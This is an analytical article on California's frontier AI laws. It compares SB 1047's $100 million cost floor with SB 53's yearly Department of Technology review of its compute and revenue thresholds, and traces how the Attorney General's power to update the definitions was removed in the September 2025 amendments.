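Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, announced the floor at a public meeting shortly before the June 2024 amendments. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, described the target there as a very small number of companies "spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train their models". Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that a commitment to avoid accidentally covering startups had motivated the $100 million requirement.

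A compute threshold alone could not have given startups that assurance, because falling prices might have allowed a startup safely below 10^26 in 2024 to exceed it a few years later. The floor would have kept such a startup outside the law without any action by the agency. It could serve as a promise only if the agency could not change it, because a company deciding whether to build models in California could not know who would run the agency in 2028. Supporters emphasized this limit. The privacy committee stressed that only future legislation could alter the floor, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states twice that the agency could not change the dollar amounts.

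The floor also made the bill's effect on academics easier to defend, since few of them could spend $100 million on a single model. But the exemption depended on the model's cost, not the developer's size, so it would also have covered a $60 million model from one of the world's largest technology companies. SB 53 instead uses company revenue to decide who has its heavier duties.

Most of the critics who had complained about startups were not satisfied. Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener dated 2 August, called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because even young AI companies routinely exceeded it. It cited several startups that had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. That is weak evidence, since a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on compute for one model. The letter also counted at least three existing models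 above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning a covered model, and developers had trained the three from scratch.

The firm's argument about growth was stronger. It cited an estimate that the compute used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At constant prices, a developer whose compute grew at that rate would go from spending $25 million to more than $100 million in a year. The floor kept falling prices from bringing startups under the law, but it did not exempt a startup whose own spending grew past $100 million. The letter was also right that fine-tuning had no cost condition at the time. The legislature added one later that month.

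No dollar amount would have satisfied Midha, whose core objection was to regulating models at all instead of the people who misuse them. The California Chamber of Commerce objected on similar grounds and still worried about startups after the June amendments.

Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, was dismayed that the June amendments had added the floor and dropped the performance test, which would have reached more models as methods improved. With the floor, Mowshowitz wrote, the law "weakens further" over time. But Mowshowitz hoped the practical effect would be small, because the largest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million, and anyone training a model near the floor would be following others who had already built a bigger one.

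That is reassuring if the main purpose is to learn about a dangerous ability when it first appears, since the first model to have it would probably be expensive. It is less reassuring if the purpose is to prevent harm, because a cheaper model that acquired the same ability a year later could give the same help to someone making a weapon, and SB 1047 would not have required its developer to test for it.

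## What SB 53's annual review does and does not do

In its yearly review under SB 53, the Department of Technology may recommend changes to all three definitions that determine who has duties under the law, but its recommendations have no legal force. It may even recommend replacing computing power as the measure, and the law has no fixed dollar floor that the department must leave unchanged in its recommendations.

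Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code, reproduced on Public.Law, sets out the review. Subdivision (a) lists the definitions and an aim for each, subdivision (b) lists what the department must consider, and subdivision (c) requires a report to the legislature.

### The three definitions and their aims

| Definition | Current test | Aim the department must pursue |
|---|---|---|
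| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Cover foundation models at the frontier of AI development |
| Frontier developer | A person who has trained, or started training, a frontier model and has used or intends to use that much compute on it | Cover developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer whose revenue, with its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year | Cover well-resourced frontier developers |

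The department must recommend "whether and how" to update these definitions, so it may recommend no change. Changing the 10^26 threshold in the definition of "frontier model" would affect all three definitions, because "frontier developer" is defined using that threshold and a "large frontier developer" must be a frontier developer.

The first aim is relative, so the threshold that meets it changes as the frontier moves. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) repeats a projection that some models would use about 100 times as much training compute in 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. If that happened, a threshold that kept pace with the largest models would rise from 10^26 operations in 2026 to 10^28 in 2030, more than tripling every year. Meeting the same aim could also require a lower threshold, for example if leading developers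 learned to train their best models with 8 × 10^25 operations.

Lawyers have mostly expected the threshold to rise. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the review as a response to "scope creep", in which advances in computing and continued investment bring more developers under the law. A finding in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) supports this reading, calling for legislation to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But the law does not define how far behind the largest models the frontier extends. The department would have to decide, for instance, whether a model trained with a tenth of the compute of the largest one is still at the frontier.

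The second aim concerns companies. The current definition of a frontier developer includes a company that "has trained" a frontier model, with no time limit. A company that trained one such model in 2026 and then left the field would still meet the definition in 2036. The department could recommend a time limit.

The definition also requires that the developer itself has used, or intends to use, enough compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and another fine-tunes it with 10^24. On the most natural reading, the second company is not a frontier developer, because it did not use enough compute itself. SB 1047 dealt with such companies through a separate fine-tuning threshold. SB 53 has no such threshold, but the department could recommend adding one.

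The list omits other definitions that affect the law's scope, including those of "foundation model", "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". A press release from the Governor of California (2025) on the signing of SB 53 said that the department would recommend "appropriate updates to the law", which suggests a broader review than the section requires. The committee's analysis understates the department's duty by stating that the department "may offer guidance", when section 22757.14 requires it to make recommendations.

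### What the department must consider

The department must take five matters into account:

- similar thresholds for managing catastrophic risk in international standards or in federal law, guidance or regulations;
- input from stakeholders, including academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- how far a developer can tell, before it begins to train or deploy a model, whether the law will apply to it;
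- how complicated it is to tell whether a developer or model is covered;
- whether people other than the developer can verify the answer.

The first two resemble factors in SB 1047, but the last three are new. They support keeping training compute as the measure, for the same practical reasons that attracted legislators to it. Revenue also meets them fairly well. A company knows by early January whether its revenue passed $500 million the year before, though outsiders may struggle to check this if the company is private.

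None of the five matters directly concerns how dangerous models are. SB 1047's list included the compute used to train dangerous covered models, but under SB 53 the department would consider such evidence only as part of its general duty to assess developments "relevant to the purposes" of the law.

These aims can conflict. Suppose the department considers replacing the compute threshold with a test of whether a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. A developer planning to train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations knows in advance that it will not be a frontier model under the current definition, but under the proposed test the developer would have to train the model to find out. If the finished model could guide a novice, the law would cover a dangerous model that the compute threshold misses.

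The test would track risk better but do worse on all three practical points. The developer would learn later whether the definition applied. Someone would have to specify the tasks, how much help counts and how to score it. Outsiders would need access to the model to verify the result, which could still depend on how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability. Early drafts of SB 1047 had a performance test with some of the same drawbacks.

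Learning late that a model meets the definition would matter less under SB 53 than under SB 1047, which had duties that began before training. A frontier developer must publish its transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, so a test shortly before release could be early enough. That test would be too late for some of a large developer's duties, because the framework it must publish and follow covers the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally.

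One compromise would keep 10^26 as an automatic trigger and test only models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Developers of models outside that range would know in advance whether their models met the definition, but the definition would be more complicated. Section 22757.14 does not rank the five matters, and it calls for earlier and simpler determinations only "if possible". The department could therefore justify recommending the compute threshold, the capability test or the compromise.

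### The duty to follow a federal definition

If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department "shall align" with it as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. This duty does not extend to federal guidance or international standards. For example, the department must consider the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations but need not follow it. SB 1047 would have required its agency only to consider federal thresholds.

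Congress could supply such a definition, possibly through an AI bill called the FRONTIER Act. In late August 2026, a House member was still pressing for a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

If Congress set a threshold of 10^27 operations, the department would start from that number but would also have to consider whether it served California's purposes. If every leading developer was training models well above 10^27, the threshold would probably serve those purposes, and the department would then have to recommend it. If some of the most advanced models took only 4 × 10^26 operations, the federal definition would exempt models that SB 53 is meant to cover. The department could then recommend a lower threshold, or recommend adopting other parts of the federal definition and keeping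 California's number.

The wording leaves unclear which federal definitions count. The department must consider thresholds "for the management of catastrophic risk", but the clause on alignment does not repeat that phrase. A definition that Congress wrote for another purpose, such as government purchasing, might therefore count, although the department could still reject it as inconsistent with the purposes of SB 53.

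Even a suitable federal definition would change only the recommendation to the legislature. California's threshold would remain at 10^26 until the legislature changed it, unless the federal law overrode the state's. Until then, a developer could be covered by California's law but not by the federal one.

### A wider subject and a weaker effect

The department can examine far more than SB 1047's agency could have changed:

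| Question | Agency under SB 1047 | Department under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The compute threshold | Could change it by regulation | Can recommend a change |
| Using compute as the measure | Could not change it | Can recommend another measure |
| The financial test | Could not change it | Can recommend a change |
| The definition of a developer | Could not change it | Can recommend a change |
| Yearly duty | Update the thresholds | Recommend whether and how to update |
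| Approval needed for a change | Board of Frontier Models, after legal review | Both houses and normally the governor |

The department can therefore propose remedies that SB 1047's agency could not have adopted. It could recommend counting the compute a model uses when it runs, or the compute used to train a larger model from which a smaller one learned. It could also recommend letting an agency revise the threshold by regulation. A draft of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power, but the legislature removed it before passing the bill.

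### How the revenue test replaced the cost floor

SB 1047's financial test applied to the cost of a model, while SB 53's applies to the gross revenue of a company and its affiliates, meaning businesses that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. The revenue need not come from AI or from California. According to the committee's analysis, late amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, one of several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

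SB 1047 did not cover models below its cost threshold at all, whereas a frontier developer below SB 53's revenue threshold avoids only the heavier duties.

A startup with $40 million in revenue might train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. At the illustrative price of 7.2 × 10^17 operations per dollar, the compute would cost about $278 million. SB 1047 would have applied to the model in full, but under SB 53 the startup has only the lighter duties.

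Suppose a company with $100 billion in revenue trains a model with 4.3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of about $60 million. Neither bill's initial definition covers that model. If SB 1047's agency had lowered the compute threshold to 4 × 10^25, the cost floor would still have excluded the model. If the legislature made the same change to SB 53, which has no cost floor, the model would become a frontier model and the company would have the full set of duties.

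The department must aim for a definition that covers "well-resourced" developers, but revenue is an imperfect measure of resources. A new company that raised $2 billion from investors and spent most of it on chips would have ample resources, but if it earned nothing from customers, it would not be a large frontier developer. The department could recommend adding research spending or money raised from investors to the test, although a company's funding may be harder to verify than its revenue.

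The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A frontier developer whose revenue grows from $300 million in 2026 to $900 million in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. This gives companies time to prepare, but the heavier duties can begin up to a year after a company passes the threshold.

Unlike SB 1047's cost floor, the $500 million threshold in section 22757.11 is not indexed to inflation. If inflation ran at 3 percent a year, $500 million in 2036 would be worth about $372 million in 2026 dollars, so smaller companies would gradually meet the test. This effect is slow compared with the growth of a successful AI company, and the department can recommend an adjustment. The $1 billion property damage figure in the definition of catastrophic risk is not indexed either, and the yearly review does not cover that definition.

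### The first review

The California Department of Technology collected public input for the first review through an online form, with a section for each of the three definitions and one for optional comments. Both individuals and organizations could respond. The department said it would review only input submitted through the form before 1 June 2026. It also offered information sessions on how to submit input, but not on what the definitions should be.

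The form's privacy notice told respondents not to include confidential or proprietary information, because the department might publish all the responses with their authors' names. Publication would let outsiders see what each respondent had asked for. But the notice discouraged developers from using the form to provide some of the most useful evidence, such as exactly how much compute was used for unreleased models.

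The closing date fell seven months before the report was due. The department could still use later evidence, since section 22757.14 requires it to assess "recent evidence and developments", but a respondent who learned something new in September could no longer submit it through the form.

The first report is due by 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, neither the report nor the public submissions had appeared. The July 2026 version of the California Department of Technology's *Reports to the State Legislature* listed eleven reports for that year, none on frontier AI definitions. The state's register of required reports, the Legislative Data Center's *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in August. The register lists further due dates every January, with no end date.

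The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, so it had to do the work in 2026. Some summaries misleadingly treat the deadline as a start date. LexBlog describes the department's assessments as starting on 1 January 2027, and Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) describes the department's recommendations the same way.

Two other sets of SB 53 reports also begin on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will summarize the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General will summarize reports from whistleblowers. These summaries could help the department judge whether the definitions cover the right developers, but the first ones are due too late to inform its first recommendations. The summaries will also contain little about models below the compute threshold, for which incident reporting is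 voluntary.

A different state report appeared on 18 November 2026. The Government Operations Agency, which includes the department, prepared it under an executive order that Newsom issued in September. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends state safety standards for all AI companies, mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. Publishing it did not fulfill the department's duty to report under section 22757.14.

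### From a recommendation to a law

The department must send its report to the legislature. Unlike the reports on incidents and whistleblowers, this one does not also have to go to the governor. The California State Assembly's *State and Local Agency Reports* (2026) shows, for example, that the Assembly recorded the department's June 2026 report on digital identity and sent it to the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which had analyzed SB 53. Section 22757.14 does not require the legislature to hold a hearing, vote or reply.

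Before a recommendation can become law, a legislator has to introduce a bill, and at least 41 of the 80 Assembly members and 21 of the 40 senators must vote for it. The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house.

Under the California Constitution, an ordinary statute from a regular session normally takes effect on the first 1 January that falls at least 90 days after its enactment. This wait gives opponents time to seek a referendum. A special rule lets bills that reach the governor at the end of the first year of a two-year session take effect the following January, even if the governor signs them in October. SB 53 followed the usual pattern, taking effect almost a year after Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025.

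If the department files its first report on 1 January 2027 and recommends a new compute threshold, an ordinary bill might proceed as follows:

- 11 January 2027: a legislator introduces the bill.
- 11 February: committees can begin to act on it, because the constitution normally requires a 30-day wait.
- Early June: the first house passes it.
- Mid-September: the second house passes it, and the first accepts any amendments.
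- By mid-October: the governor signs it.
- 1 January 2028: the new threshold takes effect.

A change recommended in the first yearly report would take effect in January 2028, on the day the second report is due and 19 months after public input closed. Passing the bill to make that change sooner would not help, since even an ordinary statute signed in April 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. If the bill did not pass until 2028, the change would normally take effect in January 2029.

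The legislature can avoid the wait by passing an urgency statute, which takes effect as soon as it becomes law. It needs the votes of two thirds of each house's full membership, which is 54 Assembly members and 27 senators. The bill must also explain why the change is immediately necessary to protect public peace, health or safety. If the governor signed such a bill on 1 April 2027, the new threshold would apply that day, nine months earlier than under the ordinary procedure. Unlike an emergency regulation, an urgency statute does not expire automatically.

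Another route is a special session, which the governor calls on a specified subject. An ordinary majority can then pass a bill that takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends, so a change passed in a session ending on 1 March 2027 would take effect on 31 May. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI developers, urged Newsom to call a special session on the November recommendations or act on them under existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, promised to move quickly on AI legislation.

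The legislature does not have to wait for the department's report. Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill on 7 December 2026, the day the 2027–2028 session opened, that would impose new duties on large frontier developers and limit the compute they use to build more capable systems, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that another proposal, the Assure Act, would extend the state's AI rules to more companies. If new laws rely on SB 53's definitions, any later change to them will have larger consequences.

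### The Office of Emergency Services and federal rules

SB 53 does give the Office of Emergency Services one related power to make regulations. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative way to comply with the duty to report critical safety incidents. The federal standards must be at least substantially equivalent to California's, and the document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The document need not require developers to report to California.

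A developer that wants to use this alternative must declare its intention to the office. It then complies with California's reporting requirements to the extent that it meets the federal standards, and failing to meet those standards violates SB 53. If the federal document no longer satisfies the conditions, the office must revoke the designation.

This power changes how frontier developers report incidents, but not who counts as a frontier developer. Suppose a designated federal rule applies to models trained with more than 10^27 operations, and a developer's largest model was trained with 2 × 10^26. The developer could meet the federal standards or continue to report to the office under California's rules. Either way, it would remain a frontier developer and would still have to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model.

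## Why the power moved from an agency to the legislature

Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 rewrite of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the definition by regulation, a power that SB 1047 had given to the Government Operations Agency. Amendments dated 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before Newsom signed the bill, removed that power and replaced it with a yearly report from the Department of Technology.

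Legislative staff attributed the second step to concerns from the bill's opponents. Wiener and one of the bill's sponsors said the governor's administration had taken part in the negotiations. None of them said who had asked for this change, so any fuller explanation would be inference.

### The Attorney General's power in July 2025

When the Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, the bill protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The amendments of 8 July 2025 added duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and defined which companies would have them. In a press release the next day, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener called the bill "a work in progress" and promised to refine it with stakeholders in the coming weeks.

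The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced the July text in its analysis for a hearing on 16 July. That text defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Section 22757.15 provided that the Attorney General "may adopt regulations to update the definition of a 'large developer'" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The original definition would have applied until the Attorney General adopted a regulation, whose definition would then have replaced it.

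The word "may" made this provision weaker than SB 1047, under which the agency "shall issue regulations". The Attorney General could have left the definition unchanged every year without breaking the law. The committee's staff wrote in one place that the Attorney General was "required" to update the definition and in another that the Attorney General was "authorized" to, which is the only description the text supports.

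The power was broader than SB 1047's in another respect. The Attorney General could have rewritten the whole definition without approval from a board of experts, whereas the Government Operations Agency could have changed only two compute thresholds. The committee thought the new version might use a model's capabilities or a developer's financial resources instead of compute. At the July hearing the committee added a $100 million annual revenue test to the initial definition, and the Attorney General could have changed that figure too.

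The July text did set limits. The regulation had to apply to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and the Attorney General had to consider the same five matters that the Department of Technology must now consider.

The strictest limit protected smaller companies. If the Attorney General concluded that less well-resourced developers, or developers significantly behind the frontier, could create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the legislature a report proposing how to manage that risk, but could not add those developers to the definition until the legislature passed a law allowing it.

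Suppose that in 2028 a startup with little money had built a model that was well behind the frontier but could help a novice make a weapon. Under the July version, the Attorney General could have told the legislature about the startup but could not have brought it under the law. SB 53 still leaves that decision to the legislature, and the September amendments did the same for every other change in the definition. The July text did not define "well-resourced", so it was less clear which borderline companies the Attorney General could have covered.

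| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the definition | Government Operations Agency | Attorney General | Department of Technology |
| What the text provides | "shall issue regulations" | "may adopt regulations" | "shall make recommendations" |
| What the reviewer can change | Two compute thresholds | The definition of a large developer | Nothing directly |
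| Using a measure other than compute | Not allowed | Allowed | Can recommend it |
| Main check on a change | Approval by an expert board | No smaller or lagging developers without a new law | The legislature must pass a bill |

### The September amendments

The power to change the definition was still in the bill after the July hearing. An analysis from the California Legislature that covers the committee's July amendments still describes it. Wiener then accepted further amendments on the Assembly floor. These were substantial enough that the Assembly sent the bill back to the privacy committee, which heard it again on 11 September.

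The best evidence of motive is the analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for that second hearing. Its staff wrote that amendments made "to address opposition concerns" had narrowed the bill "in several significant ways". They listed thirteen changes, the fourth of which replaced the Attorney General's power with the department's report. Others dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

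This is good evidence that the change was a concession, but it gives one explanation for thirteen changes and does not match any of them to a particular objection. The explanation also fits some changes better than others. One change required a shorter transparency report from frontier developers with lower revenue. For companies with revenue below $100 million, this was a new duty, because the version the committee approved in July had not covered them. Another analysis from the California Legislature lists the same changes in nearly the same words, but describes them only as what recent amendments do.

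At the September hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener told the committee that the Attorney General would "no longer have the authority to issue regulations" and that the Department of Technology would instead recommend changes to the legislature. Wiener gave no reason for that change, but said the amendments as a whole followed intensive work with "stakeholders including the administration".

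Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, testified that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. He said the amendments addressed "good faith concerns about large developers", added duties for small developers and brought the bill closer to the expert report that Newsom had commissioned. Two committee members then questioned Wiener about innovation, malicious actors and companies outside California. Neither asked who would update the definition, and the committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

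### Who objected to the power

The clearest objection came from the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups, in a letter that the committee's July analysis quotes at length. The coalition objected to who would decide on changes to the bill's scope, and on what evidence. It agreed that the law should adapt, citing Newsom's veto message and the expert report, and it welcomed the attempt to let the scope evolve with the science.

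The coalition argued that the legislature should make major policy decisions. It warned against letting other bodies, "particularly ones without subject matter expertise", redefine the law's scope without enough public input or legislative oversight. It wrote that the Attorney General should by no means have "unfettered or unchecked authority" to decide who was subject to the law.

Calling the power "unfettered" was an exaggeration, since the text set an aim, listed five matters to consider and barred the Attorney General from adding smaller developers. The complaint about public input was also weak, because the bill required the Attorney General to consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government, and did not exempt the regulations from California's ordinary notice and comment procedure. The point about expertise was stronger, because SB 1047 would have created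 a board that included specialists in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, while section 22757.15 gave the Attorney General no comparable help.

On the use of evidence, the coalition argued almost the opposite, that the Attorney General could do too little. It wanted the law to depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and objected that the Attorney General could act on evidence about large developers but only write a report about small ones. It wrote that a truly adaptive law "responds to all relevant scientific evidence, not some of it". The two complaints are compatible if the reviewer considers every kind of evidence and the legislature then decides, which is roughly how SB 53 works.

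The coalition also noted that nothing required the Attorney General to examine the evidence every year. It suggested that a yearly review by a legislative oversight committee might keep the definition current more reliably, without the legislature giving up its authority. It did not commit to this solution, and also mentioned writing the bill to anticipate future national or international benchmarks for testing what models can do.

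Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association that also opposed the bill, objected in July to the definition of catastrophic risk, the burden of the safety protocols and a $100 million compute cost threshold, which was not in the July text. The committee quotes no complaint from the association about the Attorney General's power.

In September the California Chamber of Commerce wrote again, with TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The committee's September analysis quotes their remaining objections, which concerned developer size, companies that modify other developers' models, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties. None of the quoted objections concerned updating the definition, as one would expect if the amendments had satisfied the coalition on that point.

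The four groups that had opposed the bill unless amended in July kept that position in September despite the concession, and the number of outright opponents on the committee's list rose from two to five. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. Anthropic was on the September list of supporters but not the July one. In its letter, it praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The part the committee quotes does not cover how to update the definition.

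### What Newsom's veto message objected to

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before signing SB 53. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that the central question was whether the threshold should depend on a model's cost and the number of computations, or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He did not object to letting an agency update the definition.

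Newsom gave two reasons for doubting that size should determine which models the bill covered. He said the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also said it ignored how people would use a system, such as whether they would deploy it in high-risk settings, let it make critical decisions or give it sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

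"Adaptability is critical", Newsom wrote in his veto message, and any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". He did not mention that SB 1047 provided for yearly revision of its compute thresholds for this purpose. The message names the Board of Frontier Models once, while describing the bill, and does not criticize it. Near the end, Newsom promised to work towards a solution "including legislation and regulation". That phrase is too general to show that he supported letting an agency set thresholds, but it suggests that he did not oppose agency rules on principle.

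SB 1047's supporters could fairly complain that Newsom called for adaptability but overlooked the bill's main provision for it. However, that provision could not have solved the problem he described. The bill's minimum training cost would still have excluded small, specialized models that were cheap to train, and the agency could not have made coverage depend on how people used a model. If anything, Newsom's criticism supported giving an agency more power over the definition than SB 1047 did.

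The objection to size also doesn't easily explain why Newsom signed SB 53. The law relies on compute and revenue, both measures of size, and still doesn't cover small, specialized models. Its lighter duties seem a likelier reason, but that is an inference from comparing the two bills.

### What the expert report recommended

The experts whom Newsom asked for advice after the veto gave thresholds a chapter of their own. Bommasani and colleagues describe four kinds, with examples from other areas of law:

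- properties of the developer, such as its number of employees, which federal workplace safety rules use to exempt firms with ten or fewer from some record-keeping;
- the cost of development, including compute, which they compare with the tons of pollution that trigger a permit under the Clean Air Act;
- properties of the model, such as its score on a test of hacking ability, which they compare with limits on lead in children's products;
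- the model's impact, such as its number of users, which the European Union uses to single out very large online platforms.

They recommend starting with the kind of threshold that matches the law's purpose, then asking how early anyone can know the quantity, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. They take the last question seriously because an earlier AI law in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and hardly any complied. The three questions became three of the five matters listed in SB 53, in both the July and enacted texts.

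The legislature followed only some of the rest of the advice. Bommasani and colleagues caution against generic thresholds based on the developer, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. A test of company size can also cover a large firm from another industry that is only exploring AI. The privacy committee cited their doubts about using compute alone, but responded by adding a revenue test, the kind of threshold they had cautioned against. It noted that Anthropic had recently used the $100 million figure in its own proposal for transparency rules. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted the experts' warning back to the committee.

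The experts wrote that thresholds should be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification", and that compute thresholds in particular might need updating "very frequently" as training methods improve. Their main example is the EU's AI Act, which lets the regulator consider evidence other than compute, such as test results or the number of business users. The Act also has a scientific panel that can alert the regulator to risky models below the compute threshold. Both provisions let officials respond without waiting for a new law.

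The experts nonetheless took no position on who should update California's thresholds. They wrote that their report "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation or regulation". They came closest when discussing incident reports, where they suggested that lawmakers could consider giving agencies enough authority to expand what companies must report. But a footnote to that discussion gives an example of the legislature making updates itself. It has amended California's data breach law several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared.

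In a statement that the committee's July analysis quotes, Wiener wrote that the July version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust its scope "as recommended by the Report". Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, made the same argument in a joint letter with other groups. They were right that the experts had recommended mechanisms for updating thresholds and suggested criteria for choosing them, but the experts had not recommended giving the job to the Attorney General or making the changes by regulation. In September the committee's staff quoted the same passage about updating to introduce the department's advisory role, which the recommendation was general enough to support as well.

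In April, two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI had urged the experts to be more specific. In their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They warned that "without key champions, updating mechanisms will likely be left out" of California's AI laws, and thought a clear statement from the experts would help prevent that. As their main example, they said that the final draft of SB 1047 adjusted its definition only for inflation, which was wrong.

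Arnold and Bernardo predicted the objections more accurately. They expected critics to argue that updates would make the law unpredictable for companies, that agencies would extend it beyond what legislators had intended, and that agencies would lack the knowledge or staff to do the job well. They thought careful drafting could answer all three. A statement of purpose could limit the scope of any update, and fixed criteria and a regular schedule could make changes easier to foresee. The legislature could also choose a competent body and give it data, money and access to experts.

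The July text used several of these safeguards, including a statement of purpose and a list of criteria. It was weakest on the last one, expertise, because it neither chose a body with expertise in AI nor provided for expert help, and the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition attacked it for this. The legislature could have fixed that weakness and kept the agency's power to change the definition, but it removed the power and kept the criteria and the yearly schedule. The warning about champions therefore partly came true, because SB 53 still has a review but the reviewer cannot change the definition.

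### How well the explanations fit

Bommasani and colleagues report that several people who commented on their draft questioned whether the state had enough technical expertise to regulate AI, and that a few doubted meaningful oversight was possible. Such doubts could explain why the job went from the Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, to the Department of Technology, which oversees the state's information technology projects. But the amendments also took away the authority to change the definition. If expertise had been the only problem, the legislature could have let the department write the regulations.

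SB 53's lighter duties could also have contributed to the move. When a law mostly requires disclosure, an outdated definition may do less damage, so legislators might see less need for a quick way to change it. But wrongly including a company also does less damage under such a law, which makes an agency's power over the definition less threatening. The timing also gives this explanation little support. SB 53 was already mainly a disclosure bill in July, when it gave the Attorney General power to change the definition. The September amendments lightened the duties further, but neither Wiener nor the committee connected the lighter duties to the shift in power.

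Federal pressure is the least convincing of the explanations. Congress had been considering a provision to stop states from regulating AI, but the U.S. Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, and Senator Scott Wiener cited that vote when announcing the July amendments. The Attorney General's power to update the definition therefore entered the bill just after the threat of federal preemption had receded. Later amendments did accommodate federal rules, by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept federal standards for incident reporting and directing the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with federal definitions. Neither change required removing the Attorney General's power, since the Attorney General could have adopted a federal definition by regulation sooner than the legislature could by statute.

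Industry opposition is the best-supported explanation for the change. A major business coalition objected to the Attorney General's power in a July letter, the power was gone in September, and the committee attributed the change to opponents' concerns. The coalition also suggested a yearly review by a legislative committee, with the decision left to the legislature. The replacement is similar, except that a department conducts the review. The evidence strongly suggests that the letter led to the amendment, but doesn't confirm it.

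Journalists described the whole bill in similar terms. Before SB 53 passed, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called it a "watered-down" successor to SB 1047, designed to avoid "spooking industry critics". Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

The governor's part is harder to assess, because Wiener and Billen both confirmed that his administration helped negotiate the September amendments, but neither said what it had asked for. The result did favor the governor. Californians elect their Attorney General separately, so Newsom or a successor could not have vetoed a new definition that the Attorney General adopted by regulation. Under SB 53, the recommendations come from a department within the governor's administration, and the governor can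 veto any bill that would carry them out. The September version also redirected companies' incident reports from the Attorney General to the Office of Emergency Services, which answers to the governor.

That pattern would make sense if the administration wanted more control over how the law developed. It would make equal sense if negotiators thought that the official who sued companies under the law should not also decide which companies it covered. In 2024 the privacy committee had a similar worry about SB 1047's proposed Frontier Model Division, and added a board to supervise it. The administration may also have taken up complaints that companies brought to it, in which case the governor's preferences and the industry's objections would not be separate explanations.

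Records of the negotiations might show why the power moved, but the legislature has not released all of them. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a committee disclosed no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing a legal exemption that allowed but did not require it to withhold them. The newspaper was investigating late changes to SB 53's whistleblower provisions. When its reporter asked Wiener about those changes at an event on 10 November, he could not recall key details.

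## What can go wrong when an agency can change the definition

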